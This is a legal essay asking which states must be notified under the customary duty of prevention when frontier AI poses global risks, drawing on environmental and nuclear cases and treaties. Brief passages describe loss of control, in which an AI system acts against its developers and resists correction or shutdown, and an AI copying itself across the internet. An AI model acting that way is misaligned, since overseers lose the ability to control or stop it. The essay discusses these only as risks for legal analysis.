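# Which states must be notified when the risk from frontier AI is global?

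## What is the duty to notify, and why is it hard to apply to frontier AI?

Customary international law consists of the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. Under one of these rules, a state that plans a hazardous activity, or lets a company carry one out on its territory, must notify the states that the activity could significantly harm and consult them about precautions. The duties to notify and consult developed in disputes between neighbouring states, over such things as a paper mill on a shared river, where it was obvious which state to notify.

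Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time, including those still in training and those that a company uses only internally. Some experts fear that such systems could pose a "global catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of very severe harm worldwide, up to and including human extinction. No court has applied the duty to notify to AI, so anyone who wants to know what the duty would require must reason from cases about rivers, roads and smoke.

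### The duty of prevention

Notification serves an older and wider duty of prevention, which requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction or control. Many lawyers call this the no-harm rule. Accounts of it usually begin with *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada over a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes drifted into the State of Washington. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the tribunal declared in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause significant injury in the territory of another. Canada was held responsible for the smelter even though a private company owned it, which matters for AI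 because private companies build most frontier systems.

Eight years later the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, decided *Corfu Channel*. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Albania had given no warning. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment: the state knew of the potential harm, and it could have prevented or reduced that harm through reasonable action. The case did not involve pollution, which counts against the objection that prevention is a purely environmental rule.

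The best-known written form of the rule is nonetheless environmental. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which closely follows a principle adopted at Stockholm in 1972, recognises states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources, but makes them responsible for ensuring that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Principle 19 adds "prior and timely notification" and early consultation in good faith. According to Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, that addition came in the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The Declaration is not binding, but customary law is, and the ICJ (2010) described prevention as a customary rule in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*.

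*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives the fullest account of what prevention involves. It contains articles and commentary by the International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly on codifying and developing international law. The General Assembly took note of the articles, but they are not a treaty. Some restate customary international law and others are the Commission's own proposals, and the two are easy to confuse.

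Prevention is a duty of conduct. A state breaches it by failing to exercise due diligence, meaning the care it should have taken, and not merely because harm occurs. The required level of care was disputed in the *Alabama* arbitration of the 1870s, which concerned warships built in Britain for the Confederacy. The United States argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the subject, while Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. According to the International Law Commission, the tribunal leaned towards the American definition and objected that the British case overlooked a state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. A government today could therefore hardly defend itself by pointing out that its statutes do not mention frontier AI.

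The Commission describes the standard as the care expected of a good government, and that care must increase with the hazard. Activities that rarely go wrong but would cause grave damage if they did require a much higher standard of care than ordinary industry. The state must also keep up with technological and scientific change, and may have to act "by way of abundant caution" before there is full scientific certainty. The state need not run the activity itself, but if a private company does, the state must set up a regulatory framework and apply it.

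It is less settled how far these rules extend beyond the environment. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2026). Her first report, A/CN.4/792 of 4 March 2026, surveys the history and sets out questions for later reports. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) warned against treating environmental law as a template for every other field. He also observed that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence may fit poorly with dangers that are diffuse or have no clear location. Both remarks bear on AI, although he was not discussing it. The notification procedure comes almost entirely from environmental disputes, so a lawyer who applies it to AI should explain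 why it is suitable there.

### The procedure, step by step

The procedure starts with an assessment of risk. The ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), which settled two joined disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, sets out the steps required by customary international law. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must check whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm, meaning harm in another state. If so, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the potentially affected state in good faith, where that is necessary to determine the right preventive measures. The Court had first discussed assessment in connection with industrial projects, but in 2015 it said that the principle applies to proposed activities generally.

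Article 7 of the ILC Articles imposes a similar but broader requirement. Any decision to authorise a hazardous activity must rest on an assessment of possible transboundary harm, including harm to persons and property as well as to the environment. The threshold combines probability with magnitude. The International Law Commission says it includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so nobody has to show that disaster is likely. The Commission also defines risk objectively, as what a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen, so the operator's own confidence does not settle the matter. These rules answer the objection that a frontier AI catastrophe is improbable, but properly informed observers of AI disagree with one another, and the commentary gives no guidance on how to choose between them.

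Whether a state must notify others depends on this assessment. In 2015 the ICJ found that Nicaragua's dredging of a border river posed no risk of significant transboundary harm, and that finding alone meant Nicaragua had no duty to notify Costa Rica. In the companion case, the Court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the risk before building a road along the same river. But the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the Court then said it could not determine whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because there was no assessment. A state that skips the assessment may therefore avoid being found in breach of the duty to notify, though it can still be found in breach of the duty to assess.

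Next, the state of origin must work out which states are affected, which in brief means those exposed to the risk. The state of origin is the one where the activity takes place or which has jurisdiction or control over it. The ILC Articles contain no separate procedure for identifying affected states. The commentary assumes that the state of origin will manage this through effort and diligence. Under the commentary, a state of origin that discovers only later that the activity endangers another country must notify that country once it has had a reasonable time to determine which states are concerned.

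Under Article 8, notifying a state means telling it about the risk and giving it the assessment, along with the available technical and other relevant information behind the assessment. The International Law Commission explains that this covers the notifying state's own analysis as well as the raw data. Notification normally goes through diplomatic channels, or through a third state if the two governments have no diplomatic relations.

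The central issue in *Pulp Mills* was timing. Uruguay gave one mill its initial environmental authorisation on 9 October 2003 but sent Argentina the impact assessment only on 27 October and 7 November. For the second mill, the gap was at least five months. The ICJ held that Uruguay had to notify Argentina before deciding whether a project was environmentally viable, so that Argentina could examine the plan with the fullest possible information and negotiate changes. It also held that the mill companies' own disclosures did not count, because the duty to inform fell on the state. These rulings interpret a 1975 treaty between the two countries, but it is hard to see what purpose notice would serve in customary law if it could arrive after the decision.

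Custom requires one state to notify and consult another only where a planned activity poses a risk of significant harm to the other. The ICJ applied this threshold in *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022), a dispute over a small river that runs from Bolivia into Chile. Chile wanted notice of any planned measure that might affect the river, for good or ill, and complained about projects including a fish farm, a bottling plant, ten small houses and a military post. The Court rejected the claim because none of Bolivia's modest projects posed such a risk. Routine AI development would also fall below the threshold, even if a neighbouring state were curious about the technology.

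Article 8 of the ILC Articles forbids the state of origin, once it has notified other states, to authorise the activity while it awaits a reply, for up to six months. This waiting period is the Commission's proposal. The ICJ's statements of custom contain no fixed period, and the 180 days that Argentina could claim in *Pulp Mills* came from the 1975 treaty.

Under Article 9, the states concerned must consult if any of them requests it. They must agree on a reasonable time frame and look for measures that reflect an equitable balance of interests. Those two requirements again come from the ILC, but the basic duty to consult in good faith is customary law according to the ICJ. The ILC's commentary warns that consultations "must not be mere formalities", a phrase it takes from the 1957 *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain.

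The state of origin makes the final decision. Under Article 9, if the talks fail, that state may still authorise the activity, provided it takes the interests of affected states into account. The International Law Commission says explicitly that affected states have no veto. The Court reached a comparable result under the 1975 treaty in *Pulp Mills*, concluding that Uruguay bore no "no construction obligation" once the negotiation period had run out. Vinuesa's dissenting opinion (2010) quotes and criticises that conclusion. The duty to notify would therefore give a country the right to hear of the danger from another's AI project in time and to have its interests weighed, but not the power to stop the project.

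### Four ways frontier AI could do harm across borders

Four possibilities recur in discussions of catastrophic AI risk. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. The second is engineered pathogens, since a capable system could help someone design or produce a disease agent, and epidemics cross borders. The third is AI-driven cyberattacks large enough to disable power grids, hospitals or banks in many countries. The fourth is an extreme concentration of power, in which whoever controls the most advanced systems gains lasting dominance over everyone else. This could happen without any accident, with the technology working as its owners wished.

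These concerns now appear in proposals for international rules. In July 2026, ICT4Peace (2026) proposed a binding global agreement limited to what it called "inherently transboundary" risks, namely loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Its model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest to national regulators. The proposed binding agreement does not cover concentration of power, though *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists power inequalities among the problems that new treaties might address.

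Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an existential catastrophe. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers questioned thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They argue that states must regulate the danger because of the size of the possible harm, the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Lawyers still disagree about the precautionary principle's exact content, so this argument is open to challenge. Even if it succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate at home but doesn't settle which foreign governments a state must notify before a project begins.

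Suing after harm occurs is a poor alternative to notification. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the law on compensation and responsibility for AI harm across borders is underdeveloped. Even if it were better developed, the worst outcomes would leave no one to compensate.

The ILC Articles fit some of the four dangers better than others. Article 1 limits the Articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission chose to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. Under the commentary, the harm must flow from the nature of the activity and not from an intervening policy decision. Its example is a weapons stockpile, which carries an inherent risk of accidental explosion but does not itself lead to the weapons being used in war. Loss of control resembles the accidental explosion, at least where the system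 harms people or property. The harm from a pathogen is plainly physical, but a person has to choose to release it, and a state of origin might argue that this choice breaks the link between the activity and the harm. That argument may well fail, because a terrorist's choice is not obviously a "policy decision". A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital qualifies more easily than one that only corrupts records. Concentration of power fits worst, because it could happen entirely through markets and politics.

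This limit applies to the Articles, but customary law may reach further. Costa Rica's official position is that the customary duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm through information technology. But this is one state's view, and UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace. Völkerrechtsblog notes that the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change extended the duty of prevention beyond "direct cross-border harm", but the extension was to global environmental concerns.

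### A procedure that needs a list

Suppose, though, that a government accepts all of this. It hosts a company that is about to train a new frontier system, assesses the system, and finds a small but real chance of worldwide catastrophe. It can do this without knowing who would suffer, but then it has to identify particular states so that it can send them the assessment, wait for their replies and hold talks with those that ask. In *Trail Smelter* the affected state could be identified from the wind, and on the Silala from a map.

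If a risk is worldwide, the duty to notify is owed either to every state or to none. If it is owed to every state, one training run would require notice to more than 190 governments, each of which would have up to six months to reply under the ILC Articles and could request consultations. Each would also be entitled to the technical information behind the assessment, which for a dangerous AI system might include details that should not circulate widely. If it is owed to none, a state would have to give notice when its project endangers one neighbour but not when it endangers everyone, which can hardly be the purpose of a rule of prevention.

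This leaves three questions. Does a worldwide risk make every state an affected state? If it does, may the state of origin notify an international body instead of each government? And how should the consultations account for some countries being far more exposed than others?

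## How does the law identify affected states when harm crosses a border?

In ordinary cases, the state of origin draws up the list of affected states. Its officials consider what could go wrong at the site, work out where the smoke or water would go, and identify the countries it would reach. International texts differ on how likely the harm must be for a country to be listed. Most also let a country object if it is left out.

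### The wording of the four main texts

Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration covers environmental effects of any kind, and the ILC Articles cover hazardous activities in general, but neither is a treaty. Two treaties contain comparable rules for the states that have joined them. The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, adopted in 1997 and in force since 2014, covers rivers, lakes and connected groundwater that cross or form a border. The other is the 1991 Espoo Convention, whose amended text appears in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017).

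| Text | What triggers notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 19 | An activity that "may have a significant adverse transboundary environmental effect" | "potentially affected States" |
| ILC Articles, Articles 2 and 8 | An assessment that "indicates a risk of causing significant transboundary harm" | Any "State likely to be affected" |
| Watercourses Convention, Article 12 | Planned measures that "may have a significant adverse effect upon other watercourse States" | Those watercourse states |
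| Espoo Convention, Articles 2 and 3 | A listed activity "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact" | Any party that the party of origin "considers may be an affected Party" |

All four texts use the word "significant". The International Law Commission (ILC) explains that significant harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or agriculture in another state, and the effect must be measurable by objective standards. Under the ILC Articles, this test applies to each country separately. If a leak would sicken people in one country but only register on instruments in another, only the first country is an affected state.

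Principle 19 has the lowest probability threshold. Its terms "may" and "potentially" do not set a minimum probability. Read literally, the principle requires notice to every country that a project could significantly harm, however remote the chance. The ICJ's 2015 judgment also refers to a "potentially affected State", but it makes the duty to notify depend on what the assessment finds. A country that could suffer harm therefore has no right to notice if a proper assessment shows that the danger is negligible.

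Article 2(e) of the ILC Articles defines a "State likely to be affected" as any state whose territory faces "the risk of significant transboundary harm". This sets a much lower threshold than the ordinary meaning of "likely", which is "probable". A small chance of disaster counts as such a risk, so a state can qualify even if the accident will almost certainly never happen. The International Law Commission excludes only activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous.

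The Espoo Convention has no such definition, so "likely" presumably keeps more of its ordinary meaning there. A party must notify others only of activities that are listed in the treaty's Appendix I and are likely to cause significant harm abroad. Once an activity meets that test, the threshold for notifying a particular state is lower, because the party of origin must notify every party that it thinks *may* be affected. UNECE's guidance on the treaty describes even the activity test loosely, as covering projects that "may cause" significant impacts, so practice may be broader than the text requires.

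Suppose a government plans a chemical plant of a kind listed in Appendix I to the Espoo Convention, with a 1 per cent chance of a major toxic release over its lifetime. A release would kill many people in the country next door. In rare weather it could also make people ill in a country 500 kilometres away. On a literal reading of Principle 19, the government should notify both countries. Under the ILC Articles, it should notify the neighbour, because a small chance of many deaths is enough, but whether it should notify the distant country depends on how severe the illness would be. Under the Espoo Convention, someone would first have to argue that a 1 per cent chance makes harm "likely". If that argument succeeded, or if the plant's routine emissions were harmful enough, the government should notify both countries, because the distant one also "may be" affected.

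Appendix I of the Espoo Convention includes installations such as oil refineries and thermal power stations. The International Law Commission considered attaching a similar list to its own Articles and decided against it, partly because a list "could become quickly dated" as technology changed. Nobody drafting a list of hazardous industries in 1991, for example, would have thought to include frontier AI. Parties to the Convention can agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were listed, but the state of origin must consent.

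The burden of notifying one more country also varies between instruments. Under the Espoo Convention, a notified country says whether it wants to take part in the assessment. If it declines or doesn't reply in time, the party of origin owes it nothing further under the procedure, so an unnecessary notice adds little burden. Under the ILC Articles, every notified country can delay authorisation for up to six months. The Watercourses Convention gives a notified state six months to study the plans, and another six if the evaluation poses special difficulty for it. The planning state may not proceed during that time without the notified state's consent. Governments have more reason to notify fewer states when each one can delay a project by a year.

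The Watercourses Convention identifies affected states mainly by geography. Only a party whose territory contains part of the river system can be a "watercourse state", and Article 12 requires notice only to watercourse states. In an emergency, Article 28 also requires a state to warn "other potentially affected States" and competent international organisations. It defines an emergency to include a threat of serious harm to states outside the river system. But these warnings concern disasters that have happened or are imminent. UN Today describes one example from March 2026, when Moldova and Ukraine used UNECE's accident warning system during industrial pollution of the Dniester. Such a warning helps a country close its water intakes, but gives it no say in whether the factory causing the pollution should exist.

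### States that are not neighbours

None of the general definitions requires the affected state to be a neighbour. Article 2(c) of the ILC Articles covers harm in another state's territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction or control, "whether or not the States concerned share a common border". The International Law Commission's example is an activity on land that damages foreign ships or platforms on the high seas. The ship's home country may be on the other side of the world and still be an affected state. The Commission also says it cannot forecast every future form of transboundary harm. A country harmed by a route unknown in 2001 could therefore come within the definition, as long as the harm met the requirement of physical consequences.

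The Espoo Convention is narrower, and it is the only one of the four texts to deal expressly with worldwide effects. Article 1 defines "transboundary impact" as impact "not exclusively of a global nature". For example, a coal-fired power station may emit soot that drifts into the next country and carbon dioxide that warms the whole planet. The soot can make the next country an affected party, but the warming alone makes no country an affected party, even though every country experiences it. Because the definition says "exclusively", an activity with both local and global effects remains within the procedure on account of the local ones.

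### A test based on distance

The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents, another UNECE treaty, has the clearest geographic test. Governments negotiated it after the 1986 Sandoz chemical spill in Switzerland, according to the EECentre, an online resource on environmental emergencies. The spill sent a toxic plume 70 kilometres long down the Rhine to France, Germany and the Netherlands.

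The treaty applies only to sites that hold certain dangerous substances in large enough quantities. In 2000 the parties agreed on guidelines for deciding which of those sites could harm another country, and UNECE's *Decision 2004/2 Amending the Guidelines to Facilitate the Identification of Hazardous Activities* (2004) sets out the revised location criteria. A site with substances that could burn, explode or release toxic gas meets the criteria if it is within 15 kilometres of the border. A site with substances that could escape into water meets them if it lies along a transboundary or border river or within the river's catchment area, meaning all the land that drains into it. Similar rules apply to shared lakes and groundwater.

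A catchment area can be very large, so the river rule needs a further limit. The national authority in the state of origin decides whether an accident could have effects across the border, preferably after consulting any joint river commission. UNECE advises the authority to consider whether the river has a warning system and how far the site is from the border. An expert group recommended a distance equal to about two days' flow at the river's average speed. For a river moving at one metre per second, that is roughly 170 kilometres, more than eleven times the distance for an airborne release.

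These criteria identify dangerous sites, but because they measure the distance to a border, they usually identify the country on the other side too. They are less useful when a river runs through several countries. The Sandoz site was close to the German and French borders and would have easily met the river test. The Netherlands lies hundreds of kilometres downstream, far beyond two days' flow, but the plume still reached it. Measuring to the nearest border shows that people abroad are at risk, but not which states farther away should be notified.

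Even this simple test did not produce reliable notice. By a 2004 meeting in Budapest, only five of the treaty's 33 parties had notified all their neighbours of their hazardous sites, according to UNECE's *Report of the Third Meeting* (2005). Several countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia had trouble identifying the sites at all. Italy had listed some potentially hazardous sites, but told the meeting that further investigation had shown that none could cause harm across a border. Italy may well have been right, but the example shows how much notice depends on the state of origin's own judgement. The figures are more than twenty years old, but they come from countries with a written rule, a specified distance and regular meetings to check progress.

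### How the ICJ cases identified the other state

The 1975 treaty behind *Pulp Mills* applied only to Argentina and Uruguay, so if Uruguay built a mill on the river, Argentina was the only state it could have to notify under the treaty. The treaty gave the first decision about risk to a joint commission of both governments rather than to the country planning the works. That country had to inform the commission of any works that could affect navigation, the river's flow or the quality of its water, and the commission had 30 days to decide whether the plan might significantly damage the other country. If it thought so, or if its members could not agree, the planning state had to notify the other government. Uruguay authorised the mills without first informing the commission, and the ICJ held that it had breached the treaty.

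Customary law provides no such commission. In the two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, each country was the state of origin in one case and the potentially affected state in the other. The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but the right bank of its lower course is Costa Rican. Costa Rica built a road beside the river, and soil from the construction could wash into Nicaraguan water. Nicaragua dredged the river, which could have reduced the flow into a Costa Rican branch and damaged a wetland. Each government had its own view of the risk, and the Court tested both views against the evidence. It agreed with Nicaragua about the dredging but rejected Costa Rica's argument that the road had needed no assessment, noting that the road was almost 160 kilometres long and that much of it ran close to the river.

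The state of origin's opinion is therefore open to review. But the Court ruled in December 2015, years after construction of the road had begun. A judgment can establish afterwards that a government assessed the risk badly, but it is a poor way to identify the states to notify before authorisation.

In *Silala*, Bolivia and downstream Chile disagreed about what should trigger notice. Chile relied partly on Article 11 of the Watercourses Convention, under which states share information on the possible effects of planned measures, harmful or not. Neither state had joined the Convention, so Chile had to show that Article 11 reflected customary law. The ICJ held that it did not, so being downstream did not alone entitle Chile to notice. The Court considered Article 12, which requires notice of planned measures that may have a significant adverse effect, largely consistent with its own case law.

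In all these disputes, the other state was already clear from a treaty or a river. The judges had to decide whether the risk was serious enough, but never which of many possible states should be notified. Their judgments therefore contain no method for identifying affected states when there could be 190 of them.

### Correcting an incomplete list

If a state of origin overlooks an affected country "despite all its efforts and diligence", paragraph 8 of the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8 requires it to give that country late notice. An honest omission is therefore not a breach, but a government that made little effort could not use this passage as an excuse.

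The list of states to notify can also grow when the risk changes. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and adds that scientific advances may reveal an unrecognised weakness in a structure. If the reservoir could now flood a country that was not previously at risk, the state of origin has to notify that country. Similarly, an AI developer might discover after training that a system can do something its assessors did not anticipate, such as help design a pathogen.

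Late notice is less useful than early notice. The six-month pause in Article 8 comes before authorisation, so a country that learns of the project afterwards has missed it. It can still request consultations, since Article 9 also applies while the activity is under way. But by then the operator has spent its money, and the state of origin has less reason to change its decision.

Under Article 11 of the ILC Articles, a country that has received no notice can ask the state of origin to apply Article 8 if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that an activity may pose a risk of significant harm to it. It must attach a documented explanation of its grounds. The International Law Commission requires more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", because the request can have serious consequences. If the state of origin concludes that it owes no notice, it must give documented reasons within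 a reasonable time. If the requesting country is not satisfied, the two must promptly consult at its request. During those talks, it can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for a temporary suspension of the activity.

The International Law Commission describes a request under Article 11 as a way of obtaining a "second look", since the state of origin may have concluded in good faith that nobody abroad was at risk. The request does not accuse that state of breaking the law. The Watercourses Convention has a very similar procedure, but sets the suspension at six months unless the two states agree otherwise. Under the Espoo Convention, if the governments cannot agree whether significant harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission for advice. The ILC Articles' rules on settling disputes also provide for an impartial fact-finding commission.

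All these procedures work only if the omitted country knows the project exists. A paper mill on a river bank is hard to conceal, but a company can train an AI system in an ordinary data centre and use it internally for months without any foreign government noticing. Even a government that did notice might struggle to write the documented explanation, because the best evidence of danger would be in the company's own test results. Under Article 8, that government would receive the assessment only after the state of origin had accepted that it was affected.

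### What these methods assume

The usual way to identify affected states is to trace a physical path from the site to the victim. The International Law Commission writes of a physical link that operates "in response to a natural law", and the Espoo Convention refers to the "physical origin" of an impact. Engineers can estimate where water and smoke will move and how fast, which is why UNECE's experts could express the danger from a river spill as two days' flow. Location is a much poorer guide for some AI risks. A pathogen designed with an AI system's help would spread physically, but through air travel, so a distant country with many flight connections could be more exposed than a neighbour with few. If an AI system copied itself across the internet, officials could learn almost nothing about who was in danger by measuring the distance from its data centre to the border.

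The methods also depend on the danger fading with distance. Toxic gas thins as it spreads, until the harm it could do is no longer significant. The 15-kilometre rule is a rough estimate of where that happens, adopted so that officials need not calculate it for every factory. But a contagious disease or malicious software can do as much damage in the last country it reaches as in the first, so an official applying the same reasoning might never have grounds to stop adding states to the list.

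In its commentary on exchanging information, the International Law Commission writes that hazardous activities are "most likely to involve a few States". Its definition of an affected state sets no maximum number, but the procedure suits a small group. A ministry can answer questions from three governments, hold talks with each, and probably find measures that satisfy all three. The Commission also mentions an activity's proximity to the border as one sign that it may fall under the Articles, which suggests that the drafters mostly had neighbours in mind.

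A state of origin also needs to know a good deal about other countries. To judge whether a spill would do significant harm downstream, it must know who drinks the water and what lives in it. The Espoo Convention lets the party of origin ask an affected party for such information, but it would normally ask only countries it had already identified as affected. The problem is worse for AI-driven cyberattacks. Whether an attack would close another country's hospitals depends on what software they run and whether they keep working backups, and few governments would willingly share this information with a foreign state.

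Nuclear power made it difficult to define a limited danger area long before frontier AI did. Fallout can cross several borders, and governments far from planned reactors have used the Espoo Convention to argue that they should be among the states notified.

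## What happened when distant states said they were affected?

The best-known of these nuclear disputes concerns Hinkley Point C, a power station on the Somerset coast of England. Britain gave it planning consent in March 2013 without notifying the countries that an accident might reach. A government spokeswoman, quoted in The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, was confident that the plant would have "no significant adverse effect on the environment of any other country". That is reasonable to believe of a reactor that works properly. A severe accident is also hard to call "likely", and the Espoo Convention requires notice only when significant cross-border harm is likely.

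### Reactor accidents and the Espoo Convention

Britain's critics focused instead on the accident itself. Hinkley Point is 150 miles from the Irish coast, and an Irish campaign group, Friends of the Irish Environment, complained to the Implementation Committee, which reviews whether parties comply with the Espoo Convention. Austria, whose nearest border is roughly 1,000 kilometres from the site, made a more technical case. In its expert statement *Hinkley Point C*, the Austrian environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, analysed how a severe accident might affect other countries. It concluded that an impact on Central Europe could not be excluded and that the Austrian authorities would have to intervene after such an accident. It also objected that Britain's assessment had left out a worst-case release, such as one caused by an early failure of the reactor's containment, even though large releases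 matter most for distant countries.

The Implementation Committee sided with the critics. Energy Voice reported that the Committee first told Britain of a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", and that this warning applied however unlikely an accident might be. In 2016 the Committee found that Britain had not met its obligations, according to *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016) in the Irish republican newspaper An Phoblacht. By March 2017 it had asked Britain to suspend work at Hinkley, then Europe's largest construction project, according to The Energy Mix's *UN Tells UK to Consult EU Neighbours on Hinkley Site Impacts* (2017).

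But the Committee answers to the governments that are parties to the treaty. When they met in Minsk in June 2017, they did not endorse its recommendations on Hinkley. The UK government (2017) pointed this out in a letter to Germany the following month, while offering environmental information and "further engagement". This offer came more than four years after the planning decision, and the UK had not conceded that it owed Germany a procedure.

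The compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty that gives the public a right to take part in environmental decisions, also examined Hinkley. According to The Consultation Institute, it held that authorities planning a nuclear power station must consider how bad an accident would be, even if one is very unlikely. This is close to the test in the ILC Articles. Neither committee is a court, but both rejected the idea that a low probability is enough to dismiss a risk.

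Britain was more generous in a later case. Austria took part in the Espoo procedure for Sizewell C, another planned British nuclear station, and Britain answered its questions in writing in April 2022. Umweltbundesamt still complained that the assessment documents, though very long, contained no calculations for severe accidents, which Austria needed to judge whether, and how badly, it could be harmed. A state can evidently take part in the procedure without receiving the information it needs.

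### Fallout from nuclear tests

Decades before Austria worried about a possible release of radioactive material, Australia and New Zealand complained about fallout that was already reaching them. Between 1966 and 1974 France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere above French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland and 4,600 from New Zealand. In May 1973 both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice.

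In *Nuclear Tests*, Australia claimed both that atmospheric testing violated a right belonging to every state and that France had violated Australia's own sovereignty by depositing fallout on its territory without its consent. New Zealand made similar arguments. Australia could cite reports by a United Nations scientific committee, which recorded that atmospheric tests had spread measurable radioactive matter around the world. France replied that its own contribution was negligible and posed no danger to Australians' health. It also denied that the Court had jurisdiction and refused to appear.

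Under Australia's sovereignty claim, a very large number of states would have counted as affected, because the claim did not depend on significant harm. On Australia's theory, the deposit of fallout was itself the wrong, and the size of the dose mattered much less. Any country with a sensitive enough monitoring station could have called itself affected.

In June 1973 the Court ordered, by eight votes to six, that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory, and it made a similar order for New Zealand. These interim orders were meant to protect the parties until judgment, and the standard of proof was low. The Court said only that the information before it did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage to Australia. The Austrian agency later used much the same wording about Hinkley. France continued testing that year and the next.

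The Court never ruled on the merits. French leaders announced in 1974 that atmospheric testing would end, and in December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements bound France and therefore ended the dispute. It left undecided whether atmospheric tests were unlawful, whether a harmless quantity of fallout violates sovereignty, and whether a state can sue over a right that all states share. It expressly declined to say who was right about the health risk. One of the dissenting judges, Federico de Castro, reasoned that if a landowner can demand an end to noxious fumes from a neighbour's property, Australia could ask for an end to the fallout. He was applying the logic of *Trail Smelter* to states separated by an ocean.

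New Zealand returned to the Court in 1995, when France planned a final series of underground tests. This time it argued that France had to assess the environmental effects before testing. Five other states, including the Federated States of Micronesia, asked to join the case. The Court dismissed the request because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests, so it again did not decide what France owed to countries thousands of kilometres away.

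It is hard to know how much the litigation contributed to France's decision to stop atmospheric tests, because New Zealand had also sent a frigate towards the test zone with a cabinet minister on board, Peru had broken off diplomatic relations, and France was by then able to test underground. *Nuclear Tests* is weak authority on distance because the judgment did not decide whether 6,000 kilometres was an objection to the claim.

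### Micronesia and the Czech coal plant

In December 2009, Micronesia, a country of hundreds of small Pacific islands, told the Czech government that a coal-fired power station in Bohemia could affect its territory. The two countries are more than 12,000 kilometres apart, according to DW's *Long-distance protest* (2010). The station, Prunéřov II, burns brown coal and dates from the early 1980s. Its operator, the state-controlled company ČEZ, wanted to rebuild three of the station's five units and run them for another 25 to 30 years.

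Micronesia asked for a transboundary environmental impact assessment of a Czech coal plant, meaning one in which the foreign state takes part. It was not a party to the Espoo Convention (Inside Climate News, *Island Nation, Citing Climate Change Threat, Goes After Czech Coal Plant*), so it relied on Czech law instead. This was possible because, while the relevant European Union directive refers to effects in "another Member State", section 11(1)(b) of the Czech Environmental Impact Assessment Act covers any state whose territory "can be affected by significant environmental impacts" (Lopes, 2010, *FSM vs. Czech*). Greenpeace, which was campaigning against the plant, read this as including countries outside Europe. The wording allows that reading, but the procedure was originally designed for disputes between near neighbours (Kahn, *Pacific islanders bid to stop Czech coal plant*).

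Micronesia's physical argument was that the Prunéřov plant's carbon dioxide would add to global warming, which raises the sea. In a letter reported by AFP in *Micronesia upset over CO2 emission plans at Czech plant* (2010), its environment official Andrew Yatilman accepted an estimate that the plant produced 0.021 per cent of the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions. He conceded that the plant would not by itself directly cause the sea to rise, but added that only about 5,000 such plants accounted for the world's total. The two figures are nearly equivalent, since 0.021 per cent is about one part in 4,800. ČEZ argued from the small share that the plant's climate effects were "entirely marginal and unprovable", while Yatilman suggested that the number of plants responsible was manageable. He also noted that his own country emitted about one-fortieth as much as the plant.

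The 0.021 per cent figure seems to be for the old plant, which emitted 7.1 million tonnes a year. Yatilman put the rebuilt plant's emissions at 4.1 million tonnes, which would be roughly 0.012 per cent of the same world total. Micronesia did not oppose modernisation itself, but in its second letter, in January 2010, it complained that the new units would be less efficient than the best available technology allowed and asked the ministry to issue a negative statement on the project, as Baroch reported in *Micronesia objects Czech plant, due to sea level rise* (2010).

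The Czech environment ministry first replied that it was too late. Inside Climate News (2009) quoted it as saying that the ordinary assessment was at its "very final stage" and that the law obliged it to issue its statement in early January. It issued the statement on 29 April, almost four months after the deadline. A Czech regional court, Krajský soud v Ústí nad Labem, later held that missing the deadline had no legal consequences. The ministry therefore had more time to consult Micronesia than it claimed.

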